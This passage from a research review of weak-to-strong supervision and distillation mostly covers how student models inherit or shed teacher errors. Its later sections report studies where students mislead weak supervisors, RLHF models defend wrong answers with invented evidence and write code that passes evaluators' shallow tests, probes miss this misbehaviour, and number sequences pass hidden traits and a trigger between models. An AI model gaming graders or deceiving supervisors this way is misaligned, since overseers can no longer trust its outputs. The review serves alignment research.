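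Busbridge and colleagues explain this with a model in which the teacher has limited total capacity and spreads it over more patterns as it becomes more capable. Suppose the truth consists of 16 independent patterns, each of size 1, and the student can represent only the first four. The squares of the teacher's pattern sizes can add up to at most 4. A teacher that represents only the student's four patterns can reproduce them at full size, so teacher and student both have a squared error of 12, from the 12 missing patterns. A teacher that represents all 16 does best by reproducing each at half size, which reduces its error to 4. Its student copies four half-sized patterns and has an error of 13, because the better teacher used some of its capacity on patterns the student can't learn and had less left for the other four.

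Busbridge and colleagues also found a capacity gap in small neural networks on an artificial task. A student's performance first rose and then fell as its teacher became wider, and also when a wide teacher trained on more data. The gap therefore doesn't depend only on size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had earlier found that the best teacher was about 2.5 times the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues treat a fixed ratio like this as a special case, which holds when larger teachers are trained on correspondingly more data.

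They conclude that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own prediction loss. Lu and Liu's results support this for text from the training collection, at least when α is high, but not for other text. Their 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens and their 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion had similar perplexities on the training collection, 10.2 and 10.0. The two teachers improved the student's fit to that collection almost equally, but the smaller one improved the student's predictions on other text by 7.6% and the larger one by only 4.7%. A lower loss on the training collection therefore doesn't guarantee a better teacher.

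The studies also differ on α. Busbridge and colleagues found that using the teacher alone gave results statistically similar to the best mixture. Lu and Liu found a difference of less than 1% on the training collection for the 8-billion-parameter teachers trained on at least 50 billion tokens, so the studies disagree mainly about weak teachers.

Training a teacher just to help one student is not worthwhile. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training gives a better result for the same total computation if that total includes training the teacher. Even if it doesn't, ordinary training catches up once the student has enough data. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the best teacher for the training collection improved the student's perplexity by 4.3%, but training that teacher took roughly 13 times as much computation as training the student. Doubling the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter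 model, with no teacher, improved perplexity by about 8%.

### Dropping the teacher once the student overtakes it

A weak teacher is most useful early in training, when the student is still worse than the teacher. In all of Lu and Liu's runs, a higher α reduced the loss faster at the start, but with weak teachers it led to a higher final loss. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on the Gopher language models, similarly reported that a small teacher sped up a larger student's early training. The gains over a full run were fairly small, though, and the teacher stopped being useful sooner when the student was larger.

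Rawat and colleagues used the teacher only in the first phase of pretraining and then trained the student on true labels alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher helped a 2.8-billion-parameter student outperform an ordinarily trained model of the student's size on a wide range of benchmarks, with less than 70% of the training steps and about 28% less time. In one version, the teacher also selected challenging but learnable text for the first phase.

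In *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, Li, Chai and Heide (2026) add a distillation term to the ordinary training loss, increase its weight, hold it steady and then reduce it. They remove the term permanently if the student beats the teacher in two consecutive checks on validation data. For classifiers and detectors, these checks need true labels.

They tested this rule on classifying photos, detecting objects and generating images. The table shows how much sooner students reached a target score than with ordinary training, and how their best scores compared. SGD and Muon are training algorithms, and AP50 measures detection accuracy. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

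| Task and student | Target | Speed-up | Best score, ordinary training | Best score, early teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, ResNet-50 with Muon | 65% | 4.75× | 77.11% | 77.11% |
| ImageNet photos, ResNet-50 with SGD | 65% | 1.62× | 76.52% | 76.81% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, ResNet-50 with SGD | 75% | 1.36× | 95.65% | 95.08% |
| Object detection, RetinaNet | AP50 of 20% | 1.67× | 22.55% | 30.67% |
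| Object detection, Faster R-CNN | AP50 of 20% | 1.33× | 35.97% | 36.72% |
| Image generation, smaller student | FID of 60 | 2.67× | 52.27 | 47.22 |

In the largest speed-up, the student reached 65% accuracy in 4 passes through the data instead of 19, nearly five times as fast. That figure doesn't apply to the whole of training, because the target was 12 points below the student's eventual accuracy, which didn't change. The classification targets in the table were also below the teachers' accuracy, so these speed-ups show how quickly a student can catch up with a teacher, not how quickly it can surpass one. RetinaNet's best score rose by eight points, but the plotted detection runs lasted only 12 passes, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

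Li, Chai and Heide also compared dropping the teacher with continuing distillation at constant strength, and tracked accuracy for 30 passes after the student had overtaken the teacher. They conclude that continued distillation held the student back with outdated targets. The bias calculation predicts this, since the teacher's errors stay the same while the student's own estimates improve.

Not every weak teacher speeds up training. With a small MobileNetV3 (61.4% accuracy) as its teacher, ResNet-50 took 37 passes through the training data to reach 65% accuracy, up from 19 without a teacher. ResNet-18, at about 70%, reduced this to 4. The stronger ResNet-50 hardly helped the smaller MobileNetV2, which reached the same target in 57 passes instead of 60. In detection, a teacher taken from the middle of its training reduced the time from 10 passes to 6, while earlier and later versions of the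 same architecture saved only one pass.

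## When does the student inherit the teacher's blind spots?

If true labels are available, training can drop a weak teacher once the student outperforms it. This isn't possible when the student learns only from weak labels. In that case, whether the student inherits the teacher's mistakes depends largely on whether those mistakes follow a pattern.

### The same error rate, two outcomes

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 product reviews as positive or negative and gets 200 of them wrong. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels in any large group of similar reviews are correct. A student that learns the most common label for each kind of review, rather than memorizing individual labels, will label every review correctly.

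Now suppose the teacher takes sarcasm literally. It mislabels all 200 of the sarcastic reviews. A student that understands sarcasm matches 80% of the teacher's labels, while one that also takes sarcasm literally matches 100%. Training therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's mistake, and more labels from the same teacher strengthen that push.

The student can inherit a systematic error that is less consistent than this. If the teacher mislabels 80% of the reviews in a recognizable quarter of the data, its overall error rate is still 20%, and the wrong answer is the most common label in that quarter. But if it mislabels 40% of the reviews in a recognizable half, the right answer is still the most common label everywhere, and the student can filter out the errors.

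Burns and colleagues compared systematic and random errors in a setting where the student could copy its teacher perfectly. Both models were linear classifiers that answered science questions using another model's internal features, but the teacher had only some of the student's features. The student did little better than the teacher. When they instead trained the student on true labels with random errors added at the teacher's error rate, it became much more accurate than its labels. In a third test, they added random errors to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that teacher had been before the errors were added, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

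They also changed true labels according to different rules, always matching a real weak model's error rate. The students' gains varied widely between rules. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students started copying the errors much sooner than they did with a real teacher. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included the teacher's answer in a sentence such as "I think this is correct," so the student could match the teacher's labels just by repeating that answer. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. Burns and colleagues ran this test because future models may be very good at predicting human judgments, which would make human errors easy to copy.

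### How much do students copy from real teachers?

Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students copy their teachers' errors when the teachers are real weak models. When the gap between teacher and student was small, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had seen all the data once. Since the student hadn't yet seen any example twice, the fall can't have come from memorizing repeated examples, and the student was probably learning patterns in the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* shows that training for too long can also make students worse in simple networks.

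Stopping training at the best point, which requires true labels to identify, raised PGR by about 0.05 on preference data and 0.15 on language tasks. On language tasks, choosing the stopping point with weak labels gave only about a third of that gain. The 0.05 and 0.15 figures are probably slightly too high because the best scores were chosen after the fact.

Another sign is that the student agrees with the teacher more often than the teacher is right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student gives the same answer on 80. They can agree on at most 70 correct answers, so they must share at least 10 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the teacher's accuracy in many cases, on all three kinds of task.

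Shared mistakes aren't always copied, though. On a yes-or-no question, any two models that are wrong give the same answer, even if neither learned from the other. A better test of copying would compare the student with the same model trained on true labels, and count only the additional mistakes the student shares with the teacher.

This also complicates their most surprising result, that larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did. On yes-or-no tasks, a student that disagrees with a teacher's error has answered correctly, so larger students got more of those questions right, which they might have done with any labels. The result still shows that a greater capacity to copy errors doesn't necessarily lead to more copying. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least when fine-tuning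 data is limited.

The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with the teacher mainly on questions that the teacher got wrong. In a few settings, students agreed with the true answers more often than with their teachers, although they had trained only on the teachers' labels.

### When the teacher relies on a misleading cue

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. For example, most photos of cows show pastures and most photos of camels show deserts, so a classifier can do well by using the background. But it will often misclassify photos of a cow in a desert or a camel in a pasture.

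Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse how such imbalances affect the student. They use linear regression, in which the teacher learns from a limited number of noisy true labels and the student from the teacher's outputs on new data. The share of minority examples is ℓ in the teacher's data, u in the student's and t in the test. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, their errors are proportional to

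teacher: p + s(t − ℓ)²

student: 1 + s(u − ℓ)²

Here s measures how different the two groups are, and p, which is at least 2, increases with the number of background features the teacher uses.

The squared terms arise because a line fitted to noisy data is most reliable near the middle of that data, which for the teacher depends on ℓ. The student can't represent how the teacher's answers change with the background, so it learns their value at the average background in its own data, which depends on u. If u is far from ℓ, the student learns from the teacher's less reliable answers.

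The table gives the errors for p = 2 and s = 20, with equal numbers of minority and majority examples in the test.

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

In the second row, the student is worse than its teacher, and more weak labels can't fix this. In the last row, the student's data is balanced, but the student gains much less than it would if its data were as imbalanced as the teacher's. The theory also predicts smaller gains when the two models represent the background in similar ways.

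In this model, however, a teacher with unlimited true labels would be perfect even if its data were imbalanced. The theory therefore describes how imbalance magnifies the effects of noise, but doesn't cover a teacher that has learned a misleading cue, such as treating pasture as evidence of a cow.

Experiments on images come closer to that case. Liu and colleagues formed 10 teacher–student pairs from five pretrained vision models and trained only a final classifier on each model's features. They kept each teacher fixed and increased the share of minority images in the student's data. They measured the student's gain as its accuracy on a balanced test minus the teacher's.

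| Dataset | Misleading cue | Original minority share | Balanced teacher: pairs with a larger gain | Biased teacher: pairs with a smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background, for type of bird | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Gender, for age | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Indoor or outdoor scene, for cat or dog | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Background, for object | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

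Adding minority images to the student's training data usually helped the student when the teacher had been trained on balanced data, but usually hurt it when the teacher had been trained on the original, imbalanced data. This is probably because a biased teacher mislabels many of the minority images. If it labels waterbirds on land as "landbirds", adding more of those photos teaches the student to classify birds by their background. Without them, most of the labels are correct, and the student's pretrained features may lead it to use the bird instead of the background. A developer who collects a more balanced set of photos but has a biased teacher label them could therefore make the student worse.

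Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident after the first round of training. They also replace cross-entropy with

loss = (1 − P^q)/q

where P is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and q is between 0 and 1. If P is 1%, ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6, but with q = 0.7 this loss is only 1.37, and it can never exceed 1.43. A wrong label that the student confidently rejects therefore has less influence.

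The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and type of imbalance. The average relative improvement over ordinary weak-label training ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, it also outperformed the confidence loss. When the teacher was biased and the student's data was balanced, choosing confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. On the three datasets examined, almost all the chosen examples came from the majority group, and the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. This selection needs no group labels, but it works best if the student's confidence is low where the teacher is wrong. Choosing q and the number of examples to keep may require some true labels.

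### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

A teacher can also develop new blind spots when the data changes. For example, a radiologist used to one scanner may misread images from another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on one kind of data, had them label another kind, and trained and tested students on the second kind.

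The first test used ordinary ImageNet photos for the teacher and 19 kinds of corrupted photos, such as blurred or noisy ones, for the student. The student did worse than its teacher on 6 of the 19 kinds in one version of the test and on 14 in the other. When the results of the two versions are averaged, it did worse on 11.

The drops were all under two points, but the students also gained very little from their pretraining. On photos with one type of noise, the teacher was right 4.7% of the time and the student 3.9%, while the same student trained on true labels reached 40.1%. If the teacher's errors had been spread randomly over the other 999 classes, it would still have chosen the right class about 50 times as often as any wrong one, and a student with enough photos could have identified the right class. So the teacher's errors were probably systematic, though having too few photos may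 also have held the student back.

The results were less negative for more natural changes to the data. The table shows accuracy for students trained with one teacher, with the average of three teachers, and with RAVEN, Jeon and colleagues' method for combining teachers. It also includes ImageNet, where the data did not change, for comparison.

| Task and what changed | Teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, average of three | Student, RAVEN | Student, true labels |
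|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, later years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.6% | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| Medical exams, from India to the US | 25.7% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
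| ImageNet, no change | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

With one teacher, only the satellite student did worse than its teacher, and the half-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Students also beat their teachers in two tests on preferences between chatbot replies. The largest drop in accuracy, from 53.8% to 48.4%, was in another version of the wildlife test, with teachers trained at different camera locations. Changed data can therefore nearly eliminate a student's advantage, particularly on images, but these results don't show that students usually end up worse than their teachers.

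The three teachers in the table differed mainly in their random starting points. They had similar accuracy on familiar data but often differed a lot on new data, so it mattered which teacher the student learned from. RAVEN learns how much weight to give each one:

1. Train the student on examples where all the teachers agree, with equal weight on each teacher.
2. Use all the examples, and alternate between updating the student and updating the teachers' weights. Both updates reduce the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and the weighted average of the teachers' labels.

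Suppose the student gives an animal a 70% chance of being a deer and a 30% chance of being a cow. The loss is 0.36 for a teacher that labels it a deer and 1.20 for one that labels it a cow, so the update shifts weight to the first teacher. Over many examples, the teachers whose labels best match the student's predictions gain weight.

In this procedure, the student first learns the teachers' average prediction and then favours whichever teacher is closest to it, so it doesn't directly measure which teacher is right. Jeon and colleagues' explanation of why this works assumes that the average usually matches the best teacher's prediction. In most runs, the most accurate teacher got the most weight. But if most of the teachers share a blind spot, the same steps could reinforce it.

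On the three image tasks with changed data, RAVEN achieved an average PGR of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for simple averaging. The gain is about two points of accuracy, which the paper describes as a 55% improvement. RAVEN did about as well as training on the single best teacher, which a developer could identify only with true labels. It left more than four-fifths of the gap to a student trained on true labels unclosed.

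### Why larger students sometimes copy less and sometimes more

A larger student usually has better features for the task, which make the right answer easier to learn. It may also have better features for predicting the teacher's mistakes. Which of these matters more depends on the task and the teacher.

The earlier formula for the fraction of a pattern that gradient descent has learned, 1 − e^(−dt), shows how either could happen. Suppose the truth has strength d = 1, the teacher's error has strength d = 0.1, and training stops at time t = 3. The student has then learned 95% of the truth and 26% of the error. A larger student would learn 6% of the error if its features reduced the error's strength to 0.02, and 78% if they raised it to 0.5.

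Burns and colleagues' language tasks seem closer to the first case, since the larger students had learned a lot about language in pretraining and the smaller teacher's mistakes may have been hard to predict. Their linear classifiers are closer to the second, because the student had all of the teacher's features and could reproduce its mistakes exactly. This agrees with the projection argument, in which a student copies only the errors it can represent.

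The chess results may be consistent with the language results. Performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the students got larger, but larger students also performed better when trained on clean labels. PGR is measured against that clean-label performance, so it could fall even if the students weren't copying more of the teacher's mistakes.

The number of labels also affects how much the student learns of its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a linear student that has the same capacity and training rule as its teacher and is trained to convergence without added regularization. With m labels, the student's solution can use only m dimensions, so if m is small enough, it can't reproduce the teacher exactly. More labels let the student learn more of the truth, but also more of the teacher's errors. A large student with few labels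 may therefore copy less than a smaller one with many, so comparisons of student size should keep the number of labels and the length of training fixed.

### Conditions that make inheritance likely

A student is most likely to inherit an error if the teacher is usually wrong on a kind of example that the student can recognize. Several conditions increase the risk:

- **The wrong rule is easier to learn than the right one.** Students quickly learned errors that depended on question length, and a misleading background can be just as easy to pick up.
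- **The student trains for a long time on many weak labels.** Without true labels, a developer may not notice when accuracy starts to fall.
- **The teacher labels data unlike its own training data.** Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilize a student's training in this situation.
- **The teachers share the error.** As Li and Cai point out, disagreements between teachers reveal how their errors differ, but not the part that all of them have in common. This risk will increase if models' mistakes continue to become more similar.
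- **The teacher can't represent part of the answer.** In the linear model of Wu and colleagues, matching such a teacher means discarding information the student could have used.
- **The teacher fails mainly on hard examples.** Leaving those examples out may not be enough. When Burns and colleagues trained models on true solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models were no better at hard puzzles than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

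These conditions concern errors in the task labels. A teacher can sometimes also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them, which the next section covers.

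## Does weak supervision teach the behaviour that alignment asks for?

Most experiments so far score students on whether their answers are correct. Developers who align an AI system also want it to report what it believes, avoid harm, and behave the same way when nobody can check its work. A student can outperform its teacher on a test without learning to do any of these things.

### Honest answers or predicted ones?

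Burns and colleagues argue that a capable model should already represent the concepts that matter for alignment. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. If so, even incomplete or partly wrong labels might be enough to make the model report what it can already tell.

The opposing worry is that the model learns to predict what its supervisor would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose video looks best. But the video could also look good if a thief had replaced the diamond with a fake. The developers therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the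 AI's internal computations, but they can supply labels only for situations that people understand.

Two different reporters would fit those labels. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the right answer in every situation that people understand, so training can't distinguish between them. But if the fake looks real on camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says the diamond is safe. If people mislabel some of the training examples, training favours the simulator, just as it favoured the student that took sarcasm literally.

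Burns and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but students that could see the teacher's answer in the prompt mostly repeated it. Another experiment suggests that a model's answers can understate what training on weak labels has elicited. They used true labels to fit linear probes to their models' final activations. A probe on the original model averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. A probe fitted after fine-tuning on weak labels reached 78%, noticeably better than the weakly trained model's own answers. Training on weak labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the model's activations, but extracting it still required true labels.

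Burns and colleagues also concede two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. Nothing in particular trained their students to predict how small models answer, whereas future models will learn from human text how people answer, so they may be much more likely to imitate their supervisors. The students had also probably seen human-level answers to similar questions in pretraining, while a superhuman model's most important knowledge may never appear in any text, which could make it harder to draw out.

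### Does the label test the trait?

How much a weak teacher can do probably depends on how its labels relate to the desired trait. Labels that mark replies as harmful or harmless show harmlessness directly, although the teacher will get some of them wrong. Correct answers to easy questions are only indirect evidence of honesty, since a model that predicts what a human would say would give the same answers. Some traits have no effect on the labels. For instance, the correct sentiment labels for film reviews don't depend on whether the student will reveal private emails from its training data.

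Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested four properties with a 14-million-parameter Pythia teacher and a 410-million-parameter Pythia student:

- **Fairness:** whether the model predicts high incomes equally often for men and women in census data.
- **Robustness to style:** whether it can still judge sentiment after a change of style, for example into Shakespearean English.
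- **Adversarial robustness:** whether it still answers correctly when someone has altered the text to mislead it.
- **Privacy:** how little it reproduces of the emails in its training data when given their opening words.

They used three setups, giving special training for these properties to neither model, only the teacher, or both models. For fairness, this training penalized any correlation between a person's sex and the prediction. For adversarial robustness, it included altered examples. The table shows when the student outperformed its teacher and the clean-label ceiling outperformed the student.

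| Special training | Fairness | Robustness to style | Adversarial robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A student can inherit a property from its teacher without surpassing the teacher. When special training raised the teacher's adversarial accuracy from 71% to 78%, its students also became more robust than before, but they no longer beat their teacher. Students of the fairer teacher also became fairer without surpassing it. For alignment, a student that is only as fair as its supervisor might be good enough.

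The results in the last row are harder to interpret because the student's own loss now included the special training. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test this training on the student alone, so we can't tell how much the teacher's improved labels contributed. Unfairness fell by up to three percentage points, or about 60%, while accuracy on the tasks that measured fairness and adversarial robustness never fell by more than 1.5%. But when the teacher was a 70-million-parameter model, students no longer surpassed it in adversarial robustness.

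Weak supervision failed most clearly on privacy. When the teacher was trained privately, the share of email text an attacker could extract fell from 18% to 14% for the teacher, but just from 45% to 44% for the student. Only private training of the student itself reduced its rate substantially, to 26%. This makes sense because the student memorizes its own training data, which the teacher's private training doesn't protect, and the teacher's outputs can't show it how much to memorize.

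### Mistakes that the teacher cannot catch

A more worrying possibility is that students behave well mainly in cases the teacher can judge. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested for this by training students to prefer harmless replies while giving them a conflicting goal. They created the conflict either by also training the student on examples of helpful replies or by rewarding it directly for moving further towards the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. The experiments included GPT-2, OPT and Mistral models of several sizes and used 4,000 examples for each stage.

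They first found the questions that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. The "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes on which

- the student's base model, when trained on true labels, gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%, and
- the teacher gives it less than 75%.

If the conflict causes 100 new mistakes and 30 of them meet both conditions, the score is 0.3. When the models had to predict which reply people preferred, scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores rose as the capability gap widened, and they rose faster than the share of all questions that met both conditions. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger students are more inclined to deceive weak teachers.

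A simpler explanation may account for much of this. Let p be the student's probability for the harmless reply and q the teacher's. Below p = 0.5, the direct reward for harm adds half of the cross-entropy against a label of "harmful" to the loss. The teacher's label pushes the student's score up by q − p, and the reward pushes it down by 0.5p. The two balance at

p = q/1.5

If the teacher is 60% sure, a student that leans towards harm settles at p = 0.4. If the teacher is 90% sure, the balance point would be 0.6, so the student moves back above 0.5 and the reward for harm disappears. The switch happens when the teacher's confidence is q = 0.75, the same threshold that the deception score uses for the teacher. This loss therefore pushes new mistakes towards questions on which the teacher is unsure, even if the student has no representation of what its teacher knows.

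This calculation doesn't cover the version with helpful replies, and Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with other thresholds. Still, an unsure teacher's labels generally offer less resistance to a competing goal. Removing those labels wouldn't add resistance, which may be why training only on the teacher's correct, confident labels did not reduce the scores. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate size reduced the scores only partly.

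Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without any conflicting goal. They acknowledge that the result is ambiguous, because the teacher's labels are also more often wrong on questions that only the student can answer. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of deception in the ordinary sense. But whatever the student's motives, if competing goals cause mistakes mainly where the supervisor is unsure, the supervisor will miss many of them.

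### Human graders as weak teachers

Supervisors often grade a model's answers instead of supplying labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Reward models are hard to train well with weak labels, and Burns and colleagues got some of their lowest PGR scores on preference data. With grading, unlike with fixed labels, the student produces the answers, so it can earn more reward by finding ones that the grader wrongly accepts.

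Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a grader accepts all the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 70%. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that the grader accepts 65% of them, approval rises to 82.5% with no improvement in accuracy. To reach 82.5% by giving more right answers instead, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 71%.

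*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found this effect with human evaluators. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

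For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model trained on ratings from a public chatbot comparison site and another trained on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
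|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spending slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

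After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, a program that passed 26.8% of the full set of tests misled evaluators. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

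Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the misleading answers probably came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tested a probe that had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models from their own experiments. A detector that works on planted misbehaviour may therefore miss misbehaviour that arises from ordinary training.

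These were small models by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better. But Rahman and colleagues' Llama models and some of the AI agents in Anthropic's automated study also raised their scores in ways that didn't reflect real improvement. Neither study measured whether the models could mislead people.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also influence traits in a student that seem unrelated to the teacher's outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. They gave a language model a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) saying that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the sequences, without the owl prompt. When they asked this student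 for its favourite animal, it said "owl" more often than before. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) write in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why it helps if teacher and student start as the same model. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change δ. On some input, this changes the teacher's outputs by Jδ, where the matrix J describes how much each output responds to each weight. A small training step that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's then changes the student's weights by a multiple of

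JᵀJδ

The overlap between this step and δ is |Jδ|², which can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not against it, whatever the inputs are about. For example, if one weight affects both the choice of numbers and the liking for owls, copying the numbers also changes the liking. A model with different starting weights has a different J, so copying the same numbers could affect unrelated traits.

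This argument guarantees only that the student moves in the direction of the teacher's overall change, not that any particular trait becomes stronger. It also assumes that teacher and student differ in their weights, but in the owl experiment they differed only in their prompts.

The student also learns something less precise than "my teacher loves owls." *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat lovers named cats in 42% of answers and students of cat haters in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude passed on more clearly for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

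Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how each student's probabilities changed for 30 related answers, such as 30 colours. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability for green more than for emerald. The teacher's trait still gained the most far more often than the 3.3% expected by chance, but a test for only that exact trait can easily miss what the student has picked up.

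### A steering direction or a training artifact?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about what causes subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace it to a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to the model's internal activations. They found that the teacher's prompt acts much like such a vector, and that training on the numbers the teacher generates gives the student a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the trait from its answers.

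This account also predicts which traits will pass on. For four of 16 animals, adding the teacher's vector to the original model did not change its stated preferences, and none of those four preferences passed to students. The account can explain why transfer between different models is weak, because each model represents concepts in its own directions. For example, adding an OLMo model's own vector made it worse at predicting numbers from a biased Qwen model.

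Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, instead attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the fine-tuning method that most of these experiments use. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 8,000. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended heavily on the prompt. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in 0.9% when the prompt gave the model a different name.

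*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the peak at intermediate ranks came from unsuitable learning rates. Once Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. High-rank adapters also acquired a strong preference for cats when Feng and colleagues penalized large changes to the weights, and more distinct training examples increased transfer too.

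In earlier sections, regularization helped students drop their teachers' errors. Feng and colleagues suggest that here it helps students pick up the teacher's hidden preference, because that preference is the simple explanation of the data. A general shift towards cats may account for thousands of slightly unusual number choices, and a student that can't adjust each choice separately has to learn the shift.

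Another result counts against treating the effect as an artifact. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent in a small Pythia model. This contradicts Blank and colleagues, who had found that transfer needed a more sophisticated training algorithm. Low-rank training therefore makes subliminal learning much stronger but isn't necessary for it.

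The steering account explains simple preferences well but is probably incomplete. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions got better at counting letters, reaching 59.8% accuracy. The best steering vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to only 48.8%. The same study used number sequences to pass on a hidden trigger that made the student reply in French after a female name.

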